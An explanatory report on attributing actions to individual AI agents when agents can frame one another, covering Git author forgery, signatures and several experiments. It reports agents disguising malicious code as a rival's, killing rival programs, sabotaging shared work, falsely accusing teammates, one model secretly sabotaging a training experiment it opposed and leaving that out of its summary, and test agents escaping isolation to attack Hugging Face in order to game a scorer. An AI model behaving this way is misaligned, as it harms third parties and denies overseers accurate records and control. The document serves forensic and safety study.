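# Attributing actions to the right AI agent when agents can frame each other

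## What does it mean to say which agent did something?

An AI agent is an AI model running in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions such as file edits, commands or messages. Organisations now often run several agents at once on the same code repository, server or shared memory. When something breaks, the operator (the person or organisation that runs and oversees the agents) has to work out which agent broke it. Attribution means reaching a justified conclusion about who performed an action. Security investigators have long done this for attacks by humans.

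Agents make attribution harder because they write much of the record that an investigator will later read. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for forensic record-keeping in multi-agent systems, starts from the premise that the suspects produce the evidence. Framing means producing or arranging evidence so that an agent is blamed for something it did not do. An agent with write access to the record can do this by leaving evidence in it that points to another agent.

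### One deleted file

Suppose three agents share a Git repository, a folder of code stored with its full history. Agent A fixes bugs, agent B writes tests and agent C maintains the documentation. All three log in to the hosting site through one service account, an account meant for software rather than a person. One day the billing job fails because its price table, `rates.csv`, is missing. The history contains a commit (a saved set of changes) that deletes the file, and its author field contains agent B's name.

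That field is weak evidence because Git fills it from settings that whoever runs Git can edit, and doesn't check them. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) describes how a forger can copy the victim's name and email address from a public history, put them into the local settings, then commit and push. GitHub, the most widely used code host, then matches the email address to the victim's account and displays the victim as the author. In 2021 someone used this method to push malicious commits to the source code of the programming language PHP under the names of legitimate users. Git also stores the name of the committer, the person who added the commit, who may differ from the author (GitHub, *Using a verified email address in your GPG key*). But the same settings normally supply both names, so a forger changes both at once.

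The host does check the login of whoever pushes a commit, but here all three agents use the same service account. So the operator knows that somebody with that account's credentials deleted the file, and that the commit has B's name on it. A or C could still have deleted it, and so could any person who got hold of the credentials.

### From the action to the principal

"Who did it?" can ask for quite different things, and each needs its own evidence.

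| Level | What it asks in the example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Which change removed `rates.csv`, and when? | Repository history, backups |
| Account or key | Whose credentials pushed the change? | The host's login records, a digital signature |
| Instance (one particular run of an agent) | Which run issued the delete command? | The trace, a record of the run's messages, tool calls and results |
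| Model | Which AI model generated the command? | The model vendor's call records, statistical marks in the output |
| Operator | Who was running the agent? | The vendor's account records, contracts |
| Principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts) | Whose task was the agent carrying out? | Task assignments, records of delegation |

Governments that attribute cyber attacks usually work with a shorter ladder: the machine, the human at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible.

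Answering the question at one level often leaves it open at the next. If the operator had given each agent its own account, "B's account" might still cover four runs of B that were all active that morning. (How many agents those four runs amount to is unsettled in law as well.) *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), therefore recommends identifiers fine enough to separate individual instances. GitHub's coding agent links each commit to the logs of the session that produced it, and lists Copilot as author and the human who set the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). But the link is only text in a commit message, so an agent that writes commit messages could paste in a link to another session. The operator has to open the logs and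 check that the deletion is in them.

Identifying the model may not help at all in the example, since A, B and C could all run the same one. If the models differ, watermarks and similar marks can help trace an output to its source, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fairly simple manipulation can remove or forge these marks.

Finding an agent's operator is trivial when the operator is the one asking, but hard when the agent comes from outside. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence is then split between the victim and the model vendor. The victim sees the harmful requests and where they came from, but not the model account behind them. The vendor has logs for every account, but does not see what the agent did in the outside world. Neither alone can connect the agent to an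 account.

In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe China's national identity system for agents. To attribute an action to a principal, they require two links that others can verify separately, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a legal person. A shared service account weakens both links. He and colleagues also caution that any such chain can end at a clearly identified legal person who is only a front for whoever is really responsible.

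### Authorship, causation and responsibility

Suppose the traces survive and settle the question at the instance level by showing that a run of B issued the delete command. The operator then finds in the earlier traces that, an hour before the deletion, C had written in the agents' shared notes that `rates.csv` was an outdated copy and should be deleted. B read the note and acted on it. The operator had given all three agents permission to delete anything.

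B authored the deletion, meaning that B issued the command. C's note is a cause of the deletion if B would otherwise have left the file alone. The operator is plausibly responsible, meaning that it should answer for the loss. Sardianos and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, between what happened, what caused it and who is answerable. They complain that current practice conflates the three, although each requires a different standard of evidence.

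The trace is good evidence of authorship but much weaker evidence of causation, because it shows that B read the note, not that the note changed what B did. Establishing that takes something like an experiment, such as rerunning B without the note. B's own account of its reasons is not enough, since models' stated reasons often fail to match what drove their behaviour. Sometimes there is no single cause. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the record is incomplete, cases where the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, and cases where no decisive step exists because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better record-keeping helps in the first two cases. In the third, an investigator can only attribute the harm to the agents as a group.

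Deciding who is responsible requires a standard as well as facts. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) sets out two, each with conditions on control and knowledge. Under an intention-based standard, a party answers for harm if it made a free choice and actually knew the relevant facts. Under a negligence-based standard, a party answers for harm that it caused and should have foreseen. No human in the example chose to lose the price table, so nobody is responsible under the intention-based standard. It is fairly easy to hold the operator responsible under the negligence-based one, if granting unlimited delete rights counts as a cause. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists other candidates in such cases, including the developers of the framework that gave an agent unrestricted access and the company that trained the model, and notes that responsibility becomes diffuse once agents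 trigger each other's behaviour. The agents themselves are poor candidates because nobody can sanction them in any ordinary sense.

People tend to put more blame on whoever carries out an act. In one study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read stories about a hack in which the human and the AI swapped roles. When the AI had a moderate degree of autonomy, participants assigned more causality and blame to whichever party carried out the hack. An operator with the same intuition will examine B more closely than C's note, which benefits anyone who wants another agent to do the damage.

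### What counts as framing

Framing means producing or arranging evidence so that it points to an agent that did not do the thing. The framer can be another agent, a person, or an outsider who has taken over an agent. To apply the words "so that", an operator can ask whether the steps that produced the evidence served any purpose in the task other than pointing at B. This is easier than establishing that a language model had a human-like intention. Reid and colleagues similarly use words like "collude" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects.

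**Impersonation** is acting or speaking under another agent's name or credentials, whatever the aim. Suppose a rule lets only B change the billing folder, and C puts B's name on its commit to get past the rule. B gets the blame, but only as a side effect. Sharma and Kancherla mention that a false name on a commit can be used to damage the victim's reputation or to get bad code accepted on the strength of that reputation. Only the first use is framing. In both cases the name on the commit is no evidence of who changed `rates.csv`, so the difference hardly matters to the operator until it's time to decide what to do about C.

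**Concealment** removes evidence of one's own act. If C wipes the whole morning's log, the operator knows that they can't identify the culprit. If C wipes only its own entries, and B was the only other agent at work, the remaining entries point to B even though they are all true. This borderline case seems to count as framing when C chooses what to leave behind with that result, because arranging true evidence can mislead just as forging false evidence can. Sardianos and colleagues include omitting, reordering and fabricating entries among the things a dishonest record-keeper can do.

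**Blame-shifting in words** is C stating that B did it. The statement is only as credible as C, and an operator can discount it. But the boundary of this category is not sharp, because an accusation can produce stronger evidence than the accusation itself. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 models as agents. Each agent had correct work in place, either its own or inherited from an earlier session, and then received a message or file wrongly blaming that work for a later fault. The agent could not access the facts that would have cleared the work. The share of runs in which the agent accepted at least some of the blame ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 68.7% for the small model Qwen-3.5-9B, and many agents then damaged the correct work while trying to fix it. So if C accuses B, B may produce an apology and a "repair", and both will be authentic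 entries in B's own trace.

A likelihood ratio measures how weak such a confession is as evidence. It is the probability that the agent would confess if it had acted, divided by the probability that it would confess if it had not. GPT-5.6-Sol accepted false blame in 41% of runs, so even if it always confessed when guilty, its confession would have a ratio of at most 1/0.41, or about 2.4. The same calculation gives about 28 for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates come from tasks designed so that the agent could not check the accusation, and confessions may be stronger evidence when it can.

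In an **honest error**, the investigator blames the wrong agent even though nobody arranged the evidence. For example, B might set its name in the shared Git settings on Monday, and C might commit on Tuesday without changing them, so that C's commit carries B's name. Accidental evidence can look convincing, as a case from the AI Village shows. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list in mid-2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for the list for four days. An investigator who found the empty file could just as easily have concluded that somebody had erased its contents, and tried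 to find out who.

The hardest case is persuasion. Suppose C knows that `rates.csv` is in use, wants it gone, and talks B into deleting it. Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a party without permission gets a party with permission to act for it. Language models are particularly prone to this because their training does not generally teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. C has not yet framed B, since the evidence that B deleted the file is true. If C then erases its message so that B appears to have acted unprompted, C has framed B, though only about what prompted the deletion.

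### Missing the culprit and blaming the innocent

An attribution system can fail to name the agent that took an action, or it can name the wrong agent. How often it makes each error depends partly on how much evidence it requires before naming an agent, and reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose an operator investigates 100 deletions, and the name on the commit is right in 90 cases and wrong in 10.

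- If the operator always blames the agent on the commit, it gets 90 right, blames 10 innocent agents, and misses 10 culprits.
- If it also requires a matching trace, the results change. Suppose a trace survives in 60% of the honest cases, and a framer manages to fake one in a single case out of the 10. The operator now names 54 culprits correctly and blames one innocent agent, but it misses 46 culprits, 36 of them because the trace was gone.

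Wrongful blame falls from 10 to 1, and missed culprits rise from 10 to 46. Changing the rule reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the operator needs better evidence, such as traces that survive more often and are harder to fake.

Sardianos and colleagues set a strict standard of evidence. Under it, a story pieced together from a trace supports only a hypothesis, while a sealed, complete log from one independent recorder supports a description of what happened. A causal claim also requires replay experiments, and naming a principal requires corroboration from recorders under separate control. They expect most real investigations to get no further than the sealed log, so most would end without naming a responsible party. They accept this because they think naming someone on weaker evidence leads to confident misattributions. An operator who must stop an agent within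 minutes may reasonably accept weaker evidence, at least for a reversible step like pausing it.

Framing is particularly damaging because a successful frame both blames an innocent agent and clears the guilty one. The possibility of framing also helps guilty agents, since an agent that did delete a file can be defended by claiming that another agent planted the evidence.

### Hashes, signatures and two guarantees

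A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest. Changing a single character of the data changes the digest, and finding two inputs with the same digest is infeasible for the functions now in use. Comparing digests therefore shows whether a file has changed since someone recorded its digest, but not who wrote the file.

A digital signature adds a link between a record and a key. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) define the signature on a record $R$ as $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(\mathrm{Hash}(R))$. Anyone with the public key can check that $\sigma$ matches $R$, and the check fails if $R$ is altered after signing. They insist that the party under scrutiny must not hold the signing key, since it could then sign any record it liked. Git supports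 signatures, but Sharma and Kancherla found verified ones on only about 10% of commits in 60 popular repositories. GitHub's coding agent has signed every commit since April 2026, according to *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (GitHub, 2026).

Non-repudiation means that whoever performed an action cannot later credibly deny it. The definition for digital signatures in *non-repudiation*, from the US standards agency NIST, refers to an origin in a "specific entity in possession of the private key". For the deleted file, a valid signature shows which key was used, which is the key level of the table. If B's key is in a folder that C can read, the signature does not show which agent used it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public, among other questions, how to extend non-repudiation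 to agents and from them back to a human's authorisation.

Non-frameability means that nobody can produce valid evidence against a party that did not act. Cryptographers define it for group signatures, in which any member can sign for the group and a manager can later uncover which member signed. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) requires that nobody can make a signature that traces to an honest member who did not sign, even if all the other members conspire and the manager's secrets leak. *bpK#* (2026), a design for pseudonyms in national electronic identity systems, offers a weaker guarantee, which holds against conspiring users but fails if the central authority joins them. A claim that nobody can frame an agent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who or what might help frame it. For AI agents, that may have to include the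 operator's own logging system.

The two guarantees hold or fail together more often than you would expect from their definitions. If C can sign as B, then C can frame B, and B can credibly deny even what it did sign, because C could have signed it. The three agents that share one service account have neither guarantee.

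## Have AI agents framed or wrongly accused each other?

In experiments, AI agents have both framed and wrongly accused each other. They have voted out innocent agents on worthless evidence, and they have invented evidence against other agents in games that gave them a reason to. Outside such games, the closest agents have come to framing is disguising their own programs as another agent's to protect those programs from attack. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents frame each other unprompted.

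### Disguise on a shared server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment much like the case of the deleted price table. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told three instances of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. The program ran on a server that all three could change, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

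Every model in the experiment quickly assumed that the other instances were obstructing it on purpose. Each agent correctly identified which agents were obstructing it but mistook their motive, since they were only following their own instructions. The agents then disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's.

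Anthropic quotes two agents' plans to disguise their programs. An instance of Claude Opus 4.6 working on the Rust version planned to make its program report "typescript" when asked for its status. This would get it past the TypeScript agent's watchdog, a script that checks whether the right program is running. An instance of Opus 4.8 gave its kill script a harmless name so that rivals searching for it by name would miss it.

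Both disguises were meant to fool the rival agents' scripts, not a human overseer. The first is impersonation and the second is concealment. Neither is framing, because the agents were trying to keep their programs running, apparently without regard to who got blamed. But an operator who asked the Rust program for its status would also get the answer "typescript", and might well blame the wrong agent for whatever the program had broken.

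Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force (for example, one agent locking the others out) or never settled. In some runs, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview made peace after first locking their rivals out, so a truce doesn't mean that the agents behaved well throughout.

Many of the agents that made peace apologised in commit messages or text files. One instance of Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background). These agents also removed their malicious code, which is good for the server but leaves investigators less evidence to check the confessions against. Anthropic reports how the episodes ended but not how many involved a disguise, so the experiment shows that models use disguises under pressure without showing how often.

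### A saboteur in the auditor's role

A smaller experiment, in *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, put a saboteur into a team of six agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-mini. The agents shared a workspace, where they had to simulate three kinds of random network and write a scientific report. In six of the eleven runs, agent F got a secret briefing that presented five distortions of the data as scientific standards. The briefing disguised the fraud because F refused direct instructions to commit it. In every run, the coordinating agent assigned the other agents' roles at random.

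F did the most damage when it drew the role of auditor. It used its access to the others' work, which it was supposed to check, to insert a wrong calculation into all the main simulation scripts. Its teammates removed the changes and F put them back for at least six rounds, and the final data were F's corrupted version. The other agents knew F was responsible because it acted openly, but the faulty code was in scripts that belonged to them. An investigator who arrived later and blamed whoever was in charge of each script could have accused three innocent agents, even though F never tried to frame them.

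In a run where F had a different role, F and the coordinator wrote scripts that kept overwriting each other's work, and the honest auditor built a log that timestamped every change. An operator would want this kind of evidence, but the roles were assigned at random, so F could equally have been the auditor keeping the log.

The author cautions that eleven runs with one model on one task are very little evidence. Auditors also tended to accept F's distortions once F had documented them, which the author thinks is probably because of the instructions the auditors received. Only six runs involved sabotage, and they were spread over several roles, so the experiment can show that a corrupt auditor is dangerous but not how often one would succeed.

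### False testimony in games

Deliberate framing is easy to find in social deduction games, where a few players have a secret hostile role and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of the game *Among Us* in which two "imposters" try to kill six "crewmates" without getting caught. They ran 192 games with two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, and used a language model to label the imposters' deceptions. The labelled deceptions included 1,610 counter-accusations (about eight per game), 369 pieces of fake eyewitness testimony and 219 invented patterns in other players' behaviour. The fake testimony is the clearest framing, because the imposter makes up evidence as well as an accusation.

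It's hard to say what these numbers imply for agents doing real work. Deception was part of the imposter's role, and half of the imposter configurations used a prompt with worked examples of deceptive tactics. Ahn and colleagues describe what they measured as "game-bounded". Players could also lie only about what they had seen, because the game had no log or commit history to forge.

False testimony did not help the imposters much either. The amount of it in a game barely correlated with whether they won (0.06), compared with 0.43 for killings timed to avoid witnesses. Votes rarely decided a game. Only 7 of the crewmates' 105 wins came from voting out the imposters.

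An earlier study, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), found much less outright lying. In its 1,100 text-only games of *Among Us*, played by the model Llama 3.2, impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and rarely stated a falsehood. In the games of Ahn and colleagues, the labels include over 4,000 false assertions and only 62 cases of equivocation. The two studies used different models, prompts and labelling schemes, any of which could explain the gap, so neither gives a rate of false accusation that an operator could apply to its own agents.

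### Who believes a false accusation

A false accusation works best when it comes from an agent that the others trust. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 games of Werewolf, in which villagers try to find the wolves among them. The study took 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another and showed them to 40 configurations of open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Each configuration was put in the position of an honest villager and asked how far each message changed its suspicions, from −3 to +3 points.

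When a model already trusted the accuser, it made little difference whether the accusation was true. The model's suspicion of the target rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 points if the accuser was a wolf. Accusing somebody also made the accuser look less suspicious. After a wolf made a direct accusation, suspicion of the wolf fell by 0.34 points on average.

Six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did better in a preliminary test. They became more suspicious of wolves who made accusations, and when they distrusted an accuser, they became less suspicious of the target. But when they trusted an accuser, their suspicion of the target still rose by 0.63 or 0.81 points, depending on the accuser's side. An agent that wants to frame another therefore has a reason to build a good reputation first.

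An agent can also spread a false accusation that one human makes against another. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and told it that a named person had done something very serious. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and tried to post it on a social network for agents.

Independent reports that overlap make lies easier to catch, because an agent can notice when one source contradicts the others. Anthropic gave an agent four sources with overlapping information, one of which lied at a fixed rate, without warning it that any source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%. If an agent accuses another of something nobody else saw, no other witness can contradict the accusation.

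### Convictions by suspicion

Groups of agents also convict innocent members even when nobody is trying to frame them. In the AI Village, the public experiment in which agents share a chat, 12 agents once built a video game together while some of them secretly sabotaged it. Each agent rolled a die every morning, and a roll of 1 made it a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to get references to eggs into the game unnoticed. The agents could call up to four meetings a day to vote out a suspect (Tekofsky, *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*).

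GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others wary of it. On the second day DeepSeek-V3.2 announced that it had found the pattern "EGG" in the white space of a script by GPT-5. Every other agent agreed, and the vote was unanimous. GPT-5 had never been a saboteur, but it apologised anyway. Agents in the tests by Mao and colleagues similarly accepted blame for faults they hadn't caused.

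This looks like a mistaken accusation rather than framing. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced false evidence against an innocent agent, but Tekofsky describes it as convinced that GPT-5 was guilty and searching for any reason to say so. Anyone who tries enough ways of reading white space can find "EGG" in almost any script, so the pattern was about as likely to turn up if GPT-5 was innocent as if it was guilty (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The discovery should therefore have left the chance that GPT-5 was a saboteur that day at one in six, the chance given by the six-sided die.

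The unanimous vote added no evidence if the other agents relied on the same pattern without checking it. A group can mistake votes based on one bad observation for independent evidence. Besides blaming an innocent agent, the group missed a real egg from Claude Opus 4.6, which used a visual shape that the agents' text filters could not detect.

Experiments with many games also find that agents' suspicions are poor evidence. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), agents judged each other's statements in 100 games of Werewolf. On average, observers flagged 60.1% of werewolves' statements as deceptive and 49.8% of ordinary villagers' statements. A flag is therefore weak evidence that the speaker is a werewolf rather than a villager, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (60.1/49.8). Observers flagged the seer, an honest player with secret information, slightly more often than the werewolves.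 These figures cover only 324 statements. The villagers also labelled most of their own statements as deceptive, so many flags may have correctly identified deceptive statements without helping to find the werewolf.

In *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), three of the ten agents in each game were secretly traitors, and each model was tested in ten games. Honest agents running GPT-4o, an older model, cast only 10% of their votes against traitors. That is worse than chance, since an agent voting at random in the first round would pick a traitor three times in eight. Honest agents running DeepSeek-V3 cast 56% of their votes against traitors.

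Warning agents about a possible imposter can make them accuse honest teammates and perform worse. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, had four agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro play chess as a team, with 20 games in each of 14 settings. Without an imposter, the team finished with a median advantage of 198 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). When a prompt warned of a possible imposter but there was none, the median advantage fell to 46.5. The agents assumed that an imposter was present and accused each other. If one agent was honest but weak at chess, they accused that agent. Some accused themselves, including one that reasoned, "since I generated that absurd reasoning, I must have been the imposter".

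The warning did help when there was an imposter. Against the strongest one, it turned a median disadvantage of 284.5 centipawns into an advantage of 145. But a separate detector, which read the discussion and silently expelled suspects, did better. It removed the imposter in 89% of games and expelled one honest agent across all 20. Le Mercier and colleagues caution that these results come from one model and one task. Still, a team of agents asked to find a culprit among themselves will probably name someone, even if there is none.

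Agents can blame the wrong party even when they aren't suspicious of each other. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes chains of agents in which a fault entered at different points. GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first agent in 95% of episodes, regardless of where the fault entered. Its answers contained 0.046 bits of information about the fault's origin, out of the roughly 2.3 bits needed to identify one of five equally likely options. Claude's answers contained 0.715 bits. The agents could have left the origin blank, but did so in at most 0.3% of the cases they escalated.

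### Shifting blame without a hostile role

Evidence is mixed on whether agents blame others to protect themselves. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) found that models tend to blame a failure on circumstances when they are given the role of the actor, but on the actor when they are given the role of an observer. That would make agents harsher on each other than on themselves. However, *Audit Without Verification* tested whether self-protection explained the misplaced blame it reported, and ruled it out.

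*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents showed a smaller self-serving bias than humans when sharing credit and blame with a partner. Humans who had taken the safer position claimed 47% of the credit for a success and accepted 30% of the blame for a failure. Agents in the same position took 43% of each. An agent could still frame another for reasons unrelated to its own reputation, such as finishing a task.

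Agents sometimes cover up their actions without being told to. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company that was about to run a training experiment the agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a key file with zeros and then posted a summary that left this out. Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorised change once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. This is concealment rather than framing, and blaming another agent is not among the four types of failure Lynch and colleagues studied.

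So there is no measured rate at which an agent with an ordinary task, and no hostile role or briefing, plants evidence against another agent for a human to find. This is the behaviour that would worry an operator most. These experiments also don't measure how often such evidence would fool human investigators. Measuring a rare behaviour like this would take far more than the 20 runs per model that Lynch and colleagues used. Even if an agent framed others in 14% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 20 runs.

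## How did investigators reconstruct the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could work out what had happened to its servers, but not whose agents had done it. OpenAI had detailed records of its agents, but did not realise that they were the attackers until a week after the attack ended.

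The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a given software vulnerability. OpenAI meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but they could all reach Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They found a way to leave messages on it. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would help them cheat.

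### What the victim could see

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the breach three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system running thousands of actions across many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The company did not know which model was behind the attack, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because most of the agents ran an unreleased OpenAI research model and OpenAI itself had turned off some safeguards for the test. The speed and number of the actions were good evidence that the attacker was an AI system, but almost no evidence of who was running it.

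Hugging Face published a fuller technical timeline on 27 July, according to Elastic, a security software company. By then Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from 9 to 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation of how it recovered them. The agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to another company's customer and used it as their base. While shutting down the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base. It then matched the logged actions to shell commands and to records from its own platform.

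The logs from the base are weak evidence on their own, because the agents had full control of that sandbox and could have rewritten them. They are much stronger evidence because they match Hugging Face's own records, so a forger would have had to change both sets consistently. The agents could conceivably have done this, since they also gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The total of 17,600 is a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs.

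The agents had encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code.

Hugging Face had a good record of the attacker's actions but still partly misunderstood the attacker. Its summary refers to "the agent", although hundreds of agents took part. Hugging Face also concluded that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's records suggest that this was a common motive but not usually the main one. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly wanting to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

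The first disclosure also mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity". Some of this activity may have been failed actions, which an investigator who expects a cunning attacker can easily mistake for planted evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans.

### How OpenAI discovered its own role

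OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate strange activity in its own research systems, which it had no reason to connect with Hugging Face. The investigation led to an account at a third company where the agents had been storing files, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials.

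On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have those credentials revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same third-party account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI realised only during this exchange that its test was connected to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI announced its role the next day.

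Each of these links could have misled the two companies if it had been the only one:

- **The credentials.** The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. If the two matching credentials were among these, another attacker could have found them too.
- **The third-party account.** The agents got into it with a leaked credential, which anyone else could have used.
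- **The hostname.** Anyone who knows a hostname can write it into a request or a file, so an attacker could plant it to frame OpenAI.

The links are much stronger together, because an outsider framing OpenAI would have needed to know the name of an internal server and to use the same obscure account as OpenAI's agents in the same few days. The strongest evidence came later, from transcripts of individual runs, which show OpenAI's agents carrying out the attack.

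OpenAI might have caught the agents earlier. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, OpenAI investigated again, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize how significant the message board was.

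### Matching messages to agents

Artifactory's records were little help in working out which agent had written a message. Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents logged in with one shared credential, like the three agents that shared a service account in the case of the deleted price table. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI then removed that credential from new tests, but that the agents found a way to post without logging in. Investigators could instead search the transcripts for the command that had created each message.

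OpenAI let three outside researchers reconstruct the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of some 6,000 files that the agents had shared, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages.

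OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of messages, 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could identify the author of only three, so most of the attackers were probably missing from the transcripts. (OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and identified six.) OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300.

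With this larger set, the researchers drew 100 new messages at random and had an AI model search for the origin of each.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

In most of the six partial matches, the transcript ended too early or had lost the relevant part. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is plausible, but with one failure in a sample of 100, the true share of messages without an identifiable author could still be about 5%, or roughly 3,000 messages. The sample also tested messages rather than attack commands, so it does not measure how many of Hugging Face's 17,600 actions an investigator could assign to a particular agent.

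This kind of match is good evidence of authorship because it doesn't depend on the name in the message. The researchers also used these matches to check whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent, and found that it usually did. At first they misunderstood one of the most important names, "PHASEONE", which they thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They only learned on their third visit that it was an agent.

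Once the researchers knew who had written what, they could tell that "the agent" in Hugging Face's account was several agents. PHASEONE10841, which had started the message board, asked on 9 July whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next day an agent called 38148c found some and posted them. Early on 11 July, 38148c found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and that afternoon JAN183411 became the first agent to run its own code on them.

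Wijk and colleagues think that 38148c was probably acting on an order from another agent, MARB051, but they infer this from a note in which 38148c reminded itself to report to "MARB". The transcript is much better evidence that 38148c found the credentials than that MARB051 told it to look for them.

### Gaps in the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. Some ended early, and others had gaps because the agent's container (the isolated environment it worked in) had reset, which erased recent events from the transcript and from the agent's own memory. The researchers estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. One agent found messages it had written before a reset and did not remember sending them. If an operator had asked whether it wrote them, the agent could have sincerely given the wrong answer.

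The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which matter when investigators need to know which of two agents acted first. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from the known times around it. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the known times tended to come in clusters, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, which could reverse the order of two events.

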